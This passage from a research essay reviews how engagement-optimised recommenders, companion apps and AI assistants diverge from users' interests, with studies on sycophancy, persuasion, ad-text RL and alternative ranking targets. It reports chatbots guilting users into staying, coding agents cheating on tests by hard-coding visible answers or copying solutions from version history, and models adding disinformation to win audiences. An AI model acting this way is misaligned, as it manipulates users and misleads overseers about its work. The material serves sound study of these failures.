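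Cheng and colleagues obtained similar results when they used paid online workers as the standard instead of Reddit users, who may judge harshly. The percentages are out of date, because they come from models of GPT-4o's generation. Newer models may agree with users more or less than these did.

The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans on how such replies affect people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a chatbot that took their side about as readily as the commercial models, and the other half got one that disapproved. On a seven-point scale, those with the agreeable chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

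Participants also rated the agreeable chatbot's answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. Many participants described the sycophantic chatbots as objective or fair. In another of the experiments, telling participants that the advice came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not make it less persuasive.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may come from resentment at being told off rather than pleasure at being agreed with. The distinction hardly matters for a company that trains on ratings, because agreement scores higher either way. The experiments also recorded only whether participants intended to return, not whether they did.

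In this case, approval and return visits both favor sycophancy, so replacing one measure with the other would not eliminate it. A company would need to measure how the quarrel turned out, which users could report only later.

### Companions that discourage goodbyes

Rewarding chat length can encourage behaviour that people dislike even at the time. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. Users said goodbye in between 11% and 23% of the conversations in the paper's three data sets, and the share could exceed half in long conversations. An app can use a goodbye to detect exactly when a user is about to leave.

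The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short chats on each of six apps. GPT-4o ended every chat with a message such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people classified the app's reply. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for instance, it made the user feel guilty, hinted that the user would miss something by leaving, or ignored the goodbye.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
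|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, was the only one of the six without paid extras. De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that an app's behaviour follows from what its makers want. That is plausible, but the audit cannot show where the replies came from. A company might have trained its chatbot for engagement or instructed it to discourage users from leaving, but a chatbot playing a lovesick character might also beg the user to stay because characters in fiction do. Chai, the only one of these companies known to have selected replies for engagement, had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, which counts against a simple link between engagement training and this tactic.

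The trick worked in an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each participant chatted with a companion for fifteen minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| It has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| It grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 |
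| It demands an answer first | 1.46 | 55 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| It exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer, and enjoyment explained none of the effects. When the reply hinted at one more thing to share, people stayed out of curiosity. With the other replies, some people wrote back because they were annoyed, and many because they felt it would be rude not to. Of those who kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. A system that scores chats by length would count all of these messages as successes, including the protests.

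A company that measured return visits would probably rate these replies differently. In a final experiment, the same tactics made participants more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it, especially when the language was needy or coercive. Selecting for retention over several months might therefore eliminate replies in which the chatbot grabs the user by the arm. Replies that promise one more thing are more likely to survive. They held people the longest, and only 4% of those who stayed to hear more reacted negatively, so the company would see few thumbs-down ratings or deleted accounts that gave it reason to remove them.

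## What greater capability would change

A more capable system with a feed's objective could write its own content, as companion apps do, so it would have techniques that the feed lacks. It might also abandon some of the feed's techniques. For example, clickbait serves the objective less well than better videos do over several sessions, so a system that could predict that far ahead would have little use for it.

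### From choosing items to writing them

| Means | Recommender | More capable generative system |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Picks from what people have already posted | Writes a new item for the purpose |
| Exchange | Registers a click or a swipe and shows another item | Answers the user's doubts as they come up |
| Memory | Keeps a record of what the user did | Also keeps what the user said about their life |
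| Time | Sorts a list, and sometimes plans over a session or longer | Could follow a plan for weeks, through messages and tasks |

Meta already trains a language model to write ads that get clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes the model, AdLlama, which offers advertisers new wordings of their ads. Meta collected old ads that differed only in their text and trained a reward model to predict which version got more clicks. It then used reinforcement learning to make AdLlama more likely to write text that the reward model scored highly. AdLlama is trained on the same signal as a recommender, but it writes text instead of ranking content.

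In a ten-week test with 34,849 American advertisers in 2024, AdLlama raised the click rate to about 3.3%, from about 3.1% with a model that imitated a set of selected ads. The gain is modest, but Meta also restricted the model. Its training penalised long texts and large departures from the original model, it learned from past ads in a single round, and advertisers chose which suggestions to use. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal.

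Conversation makes a larger difference, at least to political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults in which language models argued for a position on a political issue. OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 shifted them 52% more.

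Information about people's existing views, their reasons and their background added only 0.43 percentage points to the average shift. But these experiments did not test influence over weeks, and a few facts about a stranger reveal much less than a user might confide over months.

### Why greater capability might make things worse

The pessimistic argument has three premises:

1. The proxy differs from the goal.
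2. Stronger optimisation widens the difference.
3. Greater skill opens means that weaker systems lacked.

If all three are true, a more capable system that maximises engagement will serve its users worse than today's feeds do.

Research has fairly well established that engagement differs from what users want, although the Twitter audit found only a modest gap. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, explains why such a gap may widen. Early in training, outputs that score higher on the proxy are usually better. Further optimisation moves the system towards unusual outputs, where the proxy is no longer a good guide to quality. The Twitter audit measured the gap for posts that people had written for their own reasons, so it may understate the gap for text that a machine writes to maximise engagement.

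Early experiments supported the claim that stronger optimisation widens the gap between a proxy and the true goal. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports on simulated agents trained on flawed proxies. One proxy, used to train a pandemic policy, counted infections and the severity of social distancing but ignored political cost. Agents made more capable through larger models, longer training or finer control often scored at least as well on the proxy but worse on the true goal.

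Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give the claim a mathematical form. Their agent has a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, as total watch time does, and it finds the plan with the highest expected score. They call the result catastrophic if its value to the designer falls below a threshold V, which is no higher than the value of the situation before anyone deployed the agent. To stay above V, the objective must contain a minimum amount of information about what the designer wants:

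Information in bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taken for the most attainable outcome. D measures how far V lies above b, which is roughly the value that results when a capable agent maximises an arbitrary objective:

D = V × log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) × log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))

If V is 0.5 and b is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. But Marklund and colleagues think the objective would need far more information in practice. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to describe millions or billions of safe outcomes in case most prove unattainable.

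The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, except within groups of similar outcomes. This assumption is doubtful for systems that generalise from large amounts of human writing, though Marklund and colleagues argue that generalising within groups of similar outcomes would not help much.

They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under fairly mild conditions, even a crude proxy can improve on the starting point if the designer keeps the agent close enough to harmless behaviour. The penalty that kept AdLlama near its original model is one such limit. A feed's dependence on existing posts probably works similarly, because it rules out most of what a stronger optimiser might produce.

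### What coding agents do with a flawed test

Researchers can measure the gap better in coding agents, because they can compare the tests that an agent tries to pass with what the user asked for. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature separately, but not a second set of tests that used several features together.

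All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, and the more capable ones did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between visible and hidden scores shrank with capability. But the gap grew with the size of the task, and among the worst runs it widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length. Giving agents more attempts to improve their work did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up the answers to the visible tests.

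"Stronger optimisation" can mean a more able model or more pressure on the score, and in SpecBench these had opposite effects. However, the gap also includes failures that don't involve gaming, since a model that is weak at programming may try to meet the specification and still write features that do not work together. Part of the stronger models' advantage may therefore be better programming.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) looked specifically for cheating. It counted a pass as a violation only if the record showed that the agent had knowingly used an exploit that affected its grade. A common exploit was to find the official solution in the project's version history. The table gives the share of passes that were violations on one coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

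| Developer | Older model | Later model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

These figures fitted the pessimistic argument well until mid-2026, when the cheating rate dropped in the newest models. Those models had passed fewer of the tasks that allowed cheating, but this explains little of the drop. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the rate still fell from 67% to 11%. In another comparison, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

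More capable models therefore do not always exploit a flawed proxy more. The developers may have trained the newest models to stop doing so, but Luo and colleagues did not standardise the test conditions, and they present the comparison as only descriptive.

Coding may also be too optimistic a guide to engagement. A developer wants to stop a system from copying the official solution, which is clearly cheating, but may count it as a success when a system keeps somebody in an app for another half hour, which breaks no rule.

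### AI persuaders against human experts

The claim that greater skill makes new means available has the strongest support. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, without knowing which, and then rated it again. The best human persuaders in each specially selected group could win up to £1,000.

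The table gives the average shift in opinion, in points, compared with people who had chatted with an AI about something unpolitical.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8 hours of research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
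| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had even chosen the issues. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching did not significantly improve their results, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead when the researchers limited it to a debater's message length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can supply rather than from psychological insight.

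The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. A system that gained from misleading people could therefore do so undetected quite often, at least in conversations like these.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. Compared with the unpolitical chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

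Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. A single conversation probably does little lasting harm, but an assistant may talk to the same person every day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

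These experiments measure the AI's ability to persuade, since the researchers instructed it to do so. They do not show that a system trained for engagement would try to change people's minds. It would have an incentive to do so only if people with the new opinion used the service more, which the experiments did not test. An assistant that argued with its users might well drive them away.

The objective also affects how persuasive a system becomes. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would shift the user's opinion most. Selecting replies this way made a small Llama model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 points of persuasion. A modest system built to persuade can therefore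 be as persuasive as a more capable one that was not. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closer to testing the incentive. Two small language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote social media posts about news articles. Twenty simulated readers chose between pairs of posts, and El and Zou retrained each model on the winners. In the more successful version of this training, Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Unlike a feed, which can only promote false stories that somebody has already written, Qwen learned to add false details itself.

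Llama's posts also became more popular, but their rate of disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, so pressure to win an audience evidently does not always lead to more falsehood. Still, across these posts and similar tests with sales pitches and election messages, nine of El and Zou's ten measures of harmful content got worse.

### A recommender that knows its users' weaknesses

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, ask what kind of knowledge makes a capable system dangerous. They simulate a recommender that picks one of 1,000 new videos for a user each day. Each video has five numbers for features related to what people value, such as its genre and story, and five for tricks, such as cliffhangers. Each user has five matching numbers for preferences and five for susceptibility to the tricks.

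Let a be the squared distance between the video and the user's preferences, and c the squared distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. Then:

Chance of watching to the end = e^(−a − c)

Value to the user of watching = 10 − 100a

The tricks affect whether the user watches a video but add nothing to its value. A negative value means the user would have been better off doing something else. Two example videos show how the user's interests can differ from the recommender's as a result.

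| Video | a | c | Chance of watching | Value if watched | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the user's preferences | 0.04 | 0.80 | 43% | +6 | +2.6 |
| Fits preferences and weaknesses equally | 0.13 | 0.13 | 77% | −3 | −2.3 |

Gorman and Armstrong compared four recommenders that earned a point whenever the user watched a video to the end. One had information about the user's preferences, one about the user's weaknesses, one about both and one about neither. The recommender with both kinds of information got users to finish 77% of videos, at an average value of about −2.4 per day. The one with information only about preferences did the least harm at first, while the one with information only about weaknesses exploited them from the start.

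Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI that knows human irrationalities is more dangerous than one that knows human values. In their model, though, this difference is temporary, because the recommenders keep learning from what users watch and all of them approach the behaviour of the one that knew everything.

A fifth recommender always chose the video that best matched the user's preferences. Users finished only about 46% of its choices, but the average value was about +3. It used only the user's preferences, and the recommender that averaged −2.4 had the same information about them. The conclusion that knowledge is dangerous therefore assumes that the AI's objective is to get people to finish videos. If its objective were the user's enjoyment, the same AI could safely have a great deal of knowledge.

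Whether users end up worse off than with no recommender depends on a constant that Gorman and Armstrong chose. If watching were worth 20 − 100a instead, both videos in the table would benefit the user, with average values of +6.9 and +5.4. The video that suits the user's preferences would still be better, but maximising views would no longer leave users worse off than doing something else.

### Why greater capability might help

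*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) notes that more capable AI can optimise a flawed proxy harder but can also predict human intentions better. The optimistic argument is that this second ability could let a system work out what users would endorse on reflection, follow a goal they state in words, and notice when a proxy has stopped tracking that goal.

No amount of capability would let an AI system fully determine what people want from their behaviour alone. A video watched to the end is as ambiguous as the empty bowl of chips in Kleinberg and colleagues' example. Gorman and Armstrong explain that resolving the ambiguity requires assumptions about what people value. One such assumption is that somebody who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that being angry is bad.

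Ordinary recommenders have little information about users besides their behaviour. Language models are trained on many accounts of what people enjoy and regret, and have probably absorbed many of the assumptions in them. A system built on a language model can also prompt users to say what they want. Facebook's new option to describe a preferred feed in ordinary language depends on this kind of understanding.

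Models can also detect when a proxy has failed. Luo and colleagues used language models to judge whether coding agents had passed legitimately. Two of the researchers independently classified 39 attempts and agreed on 31, and the models' classifications matched theirs on all 31. The test was small, and the cases people agree on are presumably easier. But a similar model might be able to detect when extra watch time comes from videos that people regret watching.

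A system can understand a goal without having learned to pursue it. Fable 5 cheated on 73% of the tasks in Luo and colleagues' comparison, which counted cases only when the records showed that it understood what it was doing. Qwen's disinformation increased even though El and Zou had told their models to stay truthful. In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, the recommender with knowledge of both its users' preferences and their weaknesses still left them worse off. Understanding can even do harm, as when the assistants trained on simulated thumbs-up ratings learned to pick out vulnerable users.

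This reply does not refute the optimistic argument, since the newest coding models hardly cheated, but it does mean that somebody has to make the system act on what it understands. Google's engineers had to notice that RecEvolve's smaller batches had made its test easier. A more capable agent might have pointed this out, but an agent rewarded only for a higher score would have no incentive to. If an agent reported that users regretted some of their watch time, its operator would have to be willing to accept a lower figure.

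## Choosing a different target, and whose target it is

Recommender operators have accepted drops in their metrics before. In 2012, YouTube added watch time to its ranking signals to reduce recommendations of videos with misleading titles. Views immediately dropped by 20%, according to YouTube's history of its recommender. The company kept the change because it believed viewers were getting more value from what they watched.

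Watch time had its own faults, and companies and researchers have since tried targets closer to what users want on reflection. Any such target has to be a number that software can calculate for a huge collection of posts. Somebody also has to decide what the target should reward, and that person may not be the user.

### Surveys that a model extends to everyone

YouTube calls its main alternative "valued watchtime". It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching only if they give it four or five. Twenty minutes spent on a video the viewer rates three stars adds to watch time but not to valued watchtime. Most people don't fill in a survey for every video, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it gets to predict the missing ones. It keeps some answers out of the training data to check the model's predictions.

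Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar method for Facebook's short videos. Every day, Meta asks a random sample of viewers how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. It reduces their answers to yes or no and trains a small model to predict them. Meta then adds the predicted probability of a yes as a term in the ranking formula, which modestly boosts videos that score well and demotes those that score badly.

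Meta's earlier rules of thumb for guessing people's interests were correct for 48% of the videos they labeled as matches. The new model is correct for 63%, and it finds 66% of the videos that people say match their interests, up from 45%. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. If these company figures are right, both users and Meta benefited.

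However, the model never observes the opinion of someone who has not answered. Its inputs describe the video and the user's behaviour, and include the main ranker's predictions of what the user will do. It learns which patterns of behaviour tend to accompany a yes answer. Two people who behave identically will get the same prediction, even if one is glad they spent the evening watching and the other wishes they had stopped.

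### Choosing the question

The company also chooses what to ask users in surveys. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2025) compared three survey questions on a large social media platform. They collected about 199,000 answers in 18 countries and tested whether answers to each question helped predict if a user would return the next day.

| Information used for the prediction | Correct predictions |
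|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| Also: how likely users think they are to come back for similar posts | 83.0% |
| Also: "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| Also: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% (not significantly better) |

Bakhshi and colleagues chose the question about returning and trained a model to predict the answer for any user and video. If p is the predicted probability that the user would call a return likely, the ranking score changes as follows:

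If p > 0.76: new score = old score + α

If p < 0.38: new score = old score − β × (0.38 − p)

Between these thresholds the score stays the same, because the prediction is too uncertain to act on. The researchers do not publish the values of α and β. If α were 0.1 and β were 0.5, a video with p = 0.8 would gain 0.1, and one with p = 0.18 would lose 0.1.

In a two-week live test, "not interested" taps fell by 2.6% and reports of bad content by 1.36%, while sessions per user rose by 0.03%. The feed evidently annoyed people less. But if a company picks its survey question by how well the answers predict return visits, its target is still return visits.

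Once the researchers knew how a person had behaved, asking whether a video had been "worth your time" did not help them predict whether that person would return the next day. This is what one would expect if people often return to things they do not value, as in the model of a user with two selves. A company would therefore have to ask the question because it wants its users' time to be well spent, since the answers would not improve its predictions of retention.

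### Judgements made days later

In AI Podcast's *YouTube Algorithm Basics*, the engineer Cristos Goodrow said that someone who spends the late evening clicking through television channels may well wish the next day that they had gone to bed or read a book. He said YouTube began surveying its viewers because of such regrets. But the surveys that Meta and Bakhshi and colleagues describe appear straight after the video, when viewers have had little time to regret watching it.

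Griffith's *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations* describes a proposal by the research group Forethought for a recommender that optimises for what users would endorse days or weeks later. Developers could build it by asking a sample of users, a week after they saw a post, whether they were glad to have seen it, then training a reward model on their answers and ranking new posts by the predicted answer.

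Sometimes the later judgement is obvious. Griffith, a programmer, once built a recommender for a job site. A perfect recommendation there leads the user to find work and stop visiting, so return visits are a sign of failure. The survey question that Bakhshi and colleagues chose would reward the wrong thing on such a site.

For videos and posts, the judgement is harder to obtain and interpret. In the discussion of Vendrov and Nixon's essay, Vendrov recommended optimising for users' "deliberative retrospective judgment", and Rohin Shah replied with several ways this could go wrong.

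In one of Shah's cases, a company collects as many judgements as it can afford, a few thousand, and trains a reward model on them. The model then gives high scores to harmful posts unlike any in its training data. For instance, it might learn to give high scores to posts that encourage people to do what they want, and so recommend posts that encourage suicide to people who are considering it. YouTube's comparison with held-back answers would probably miss such an error, because posts that are rare in the training data are also rare among the held-back answers.

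Another problem arises when the people who answer are not typical. If they disapprove of mindless fun, the recommender stops showing it to everybody, including those who wanted it. Bakhshi and colleagues tried to correct for this kind of bias by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, based on age, region and how much people used the platform. This helps only with differences that the company records, and a taste for mindless fun may not be one of them. Both problems would presumably get worse if the question were delayed, since fewer people will bother to answer about a video they watched days ago.

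Shah also doubted that people fairly judge how much fun they had, and the Netflix engineer saw no clear way to interpret subscribers who ask for documentaries but watch crime shows. A delayed judgement of the crime show, made after subscribers have watched it, would add a third piece of evidence, but it would not settle which preference is the real one.

### Scoring posts against stated values

A language model can score the post itself, without predicting what a user would say about it. Somebody writes down which qualities are good or bad, and the model checks each post for them.

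Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested this on X in the summer of 2024, and *Science* published the study in 2025. It is the independent experiment that Gauthier and colleagues cite. The software picked out the political posts in a user's feed, and a language model checked each one for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The software classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up 10.6% of participants' feeds before the experiment changed them.

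The study had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, with the first three as a baseline. For the remaining week, the software moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. The table compares each group with people whose feed stayed the same.

| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party after the experiment (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
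| Anger while reading the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while reading the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate the one-week change in warmth with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The estimate is imprecise, and for the group with fewer hostile posts the true effect could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 4 degrees. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey. About three quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, which makes it unlikely that they were giving answers they thought the researchers wanted.

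Neither change had a significant effect on time spent, likes, reposts or the number of visits, though a larger study might have detected a small effect. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than milder ones. If this holds generally, engagement ranking promotes hostility mainly by promoting politics, and a platform could demote hostile posts without losing much engagement.

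Researchers chose the target in this experiment, taking the eight attitudes from earlier research on threats to democracy, but users can also choose it. *The Ranking Effect* (2025), which studies how rank affects attention, describes a system built by Kolluri and colleagues that lets them do this. Language models score posts on 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness, and users reorder their feeds by the values they care about.

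YouTube deliberately overrules its users on news and science. It points out that people may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. It therefore asks trained evaluators to judge whether videos are accurate and their speakers reputable, and a model extends those judgements to the rest of the site. Few people would object to this for flat-Earth videos, but the company could use the same method to enforce any other judgement.

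### Ranking for approval on both sides

Bridging ranks political posts by favouring those that people on both sides of a divide approve of, so it doesn't require prior agreement on which views are good. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans like post A, while 50% of each like post B. If the two groups are the same size, both posts have an average approval of 50%. A simple bridging rule that scores each post by its approval in the group that likes it less gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 50.

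*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of bridging and related methods. The researchers ran a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. They then used a browser extension to test the five algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 American participants, including a control group.

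| Algorithm | What it did | Change in affective polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Ranked posts and comments by qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but subtracted points for insults, moral outrage and similar qualities | −0.042 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Democrats and average Republicans to find valuable, interesting and engaging | Not significant |
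| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals side with typically conservative views, or the reverse | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news on the user's topics from 95 credible and politically varied sources, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

Diverse Approval, the method closest to the bridging rule above, had no significant effect. Add News, which had the largest effect, is not a bridging method. But all five estimated effects were reductions in polarisation, and the two Uprank Bridging versions did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not establish which method is best.

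Across all five algorithms, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees out of 100. Part of this came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, which is less appealing than feeling warmer towards opponents. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with opponents and support for political violence did not measurably change.

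The effect on engagement was small. People spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Diverse Approval was an exception on X, where it significantly reduced the time people spent. Stray and colleagues conclude that a ranking that is better for society won't necessarily reduce engagement, because platforms may not have already found the ranking that keeps people longest.

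Users reported a slightly worse experience, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. So one of the two algorithms that significantly reduced polarisation also gave people a feed they liked less. The researchers chose its target, and users had not asked for it. Combining bridging with demoting toxic posts looks like the better compromise, because it reduced polarisation without significantly worsening users' experience.

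Shah had suggested that bridging could backfire. If political news nearly always divides people, a bridging algorithm might stop recommending it, and the public would become ignorant. In the experiment, people's knowledge of the news did not fall, but Diverse Approval avoided the danger by replacing political posts with other political posts.

Stray and colleagues expect stronger results if a platform adopted such a ranking for everybody, because the extension did not reach people's phones and because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more constructively. That is plausible, but writers could also learn to produce posts that score as compassionate without being compassionate. The classifier's score is a proxy too, and nobody in this experiment was writing posts to raise it.

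Somebody still has to decide whether less polarisation is worth a slightly less pleasant feed. In the discussion of Vendrov and Nixon's essay, one participant suggested leaving such decisions to mini-publics, small groups of ordinary citizens who deliberate on behalf of everyone. Shah thought this could help but saw no strong reason to expect it to.

### Written rules for an assistant

A developer can score an assistant's replies against stated values much as it can score posts. The values are usually written as a document describing how the assistant should behave. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes one it calls a constitution.

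Developers can use such a document in training by having a language model judge which of two replies fits it better. These judgments become a reward, alongside the rewards for correct answers or thumbs-up ratings, so a rule's influence depends on the weight the developer gives it. Thumbs-up ratings would outweigh a rule against flattery if they counted for enough of the total reward, as they apparently outweighed OpenAI's primary reward signal in the GPT-4o update.

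A rule stated only in a model's instructions is probably weaker still, since El and Zou's instruction to stay truthful did not stop Qwen from writing more disinformation. The language model acting as judge can also miss violations, as the filter did in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment.

One clear advantage of written rules over ratings is that outsiders can test whether an assistant follows them. If a company publishes a rule that its assistant must not try to keep a user who wants to leave, anyone can say goodbye to the assistant 200 times and count the violations, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps. Nobody outside YouTube can check in this way whether valued watch time is rising. But the company writes the rules, and its users usually have no say in them.

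### Filters that work for the user

The browser extensions in these experiments show how a user could get a different target without the platform's agreement. Each extension intercepts the posts the platform sends, passes them to a separate server, and displays them in the order the server returns. The server applied the researchers' criteria, but if it applied the user's, it would be an agent that works for the user. A person might tell it to put news from friends first, hide insults, and show no politics after 9 p.m.

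Facebook now lets users describe the feed they want in words, which sounds similar, but Meta's software interprets the request and can weigh it against Meta's other goals. An independent agent has no such goals unless its maker gives it some.

The independent agent, however, has fewer posts to choose from than the platform does. The extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge received 30 to 50 posts at a time. An agent like it could reorder those posts, but if the selection was poor, it would need another source for better ones. To add hostile posts, Piccardi and colleagues had to take them from other participants' feeds. Their extension also delayed the feed's first load by about three seconds and worked only in a desktop browser. Griffith expects platforms to change their code and terms of service to stop add-ons that hurt advertisers.

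An agent that follows instructions faithfully can also do harm. Shah imagined people who come to believe that their political opponents are terrible, ask the agent for examples and never look for contrary evidence. The resulting feed might polarise people more than engagement ranking does, even though it gives them what they asked for.

Many people would not give any instructions. Vendrov and Nixon noted that Facebook had long let users customise their feeds in detail, but that almost nobody made the effort. The Netflix engineer had seen the same thing and explained that people do not want to work on improving an app that takes up a tiny part of their day. Vendrov and Nixon proposed an easier option: the service would send users a monthly summary of how they divided their time between topics such as politics, sport and education, and let them set the division they would prefer.

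### How much effort it takes to steer a feed

A user who has no agent or useful setting can still steer a feed by ignoring what it offers. Shirali calculates how far ahead the user must plan for this to be worthwhile. His formula applies to the listener who wants calm music at work if the app offers the distracting singer's songs by default because enough other people want them.

Let B be the value to the user of accepting an offer of calm music and A the smaller value of accepting the singer. Giving in yields A every time. Refusing yields nothing the first time and B every time after that, once the app has adjusted. Over N recommendations, refusing is better if (N − 1) × B > N × A, which means:

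N > B / (B − A)

If calm music is worth 1 and the singer 0.8, N must be greater than 5. Over exactly five recommendations, giving in and refusing both yield 4 (5 × 0.8 and 4 × 1). A user who looks fewer than five recommendations ahead will keep listening to the singer, and the app will keep offering those songs. Shirali derives the same threshold for users who value later rewards less and less, with N measuring how far ahead they effectively look.

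A button that signals dislike lowers the threshold, because the user can press it and still accept some of the songs. If pressing it costs c, and k is the length of a calm listening session divided by the length of a session with the singer, the condition becomes:

N > (B − A × k + c) / (B − A)

The table uses illustrative values, with B = 1, c = 0.05 and a calm session of two tracks.

| Tracks per session with the singer | Value of the singer (A) | Planning needed without a button | Planning needed with a button |
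|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 20 | 17.2 |

The button nearly halves how far ahead users must plan when the singer is only slightly more absorbing than calm music, but it helps much less when the singer's sessions are five times as long. Buttons such as X's "not interested" would therefore help users least when the content is most absorbing. Users also have to plan further ahead when the two kinds of music are close in value, though they then lose less by giving in.

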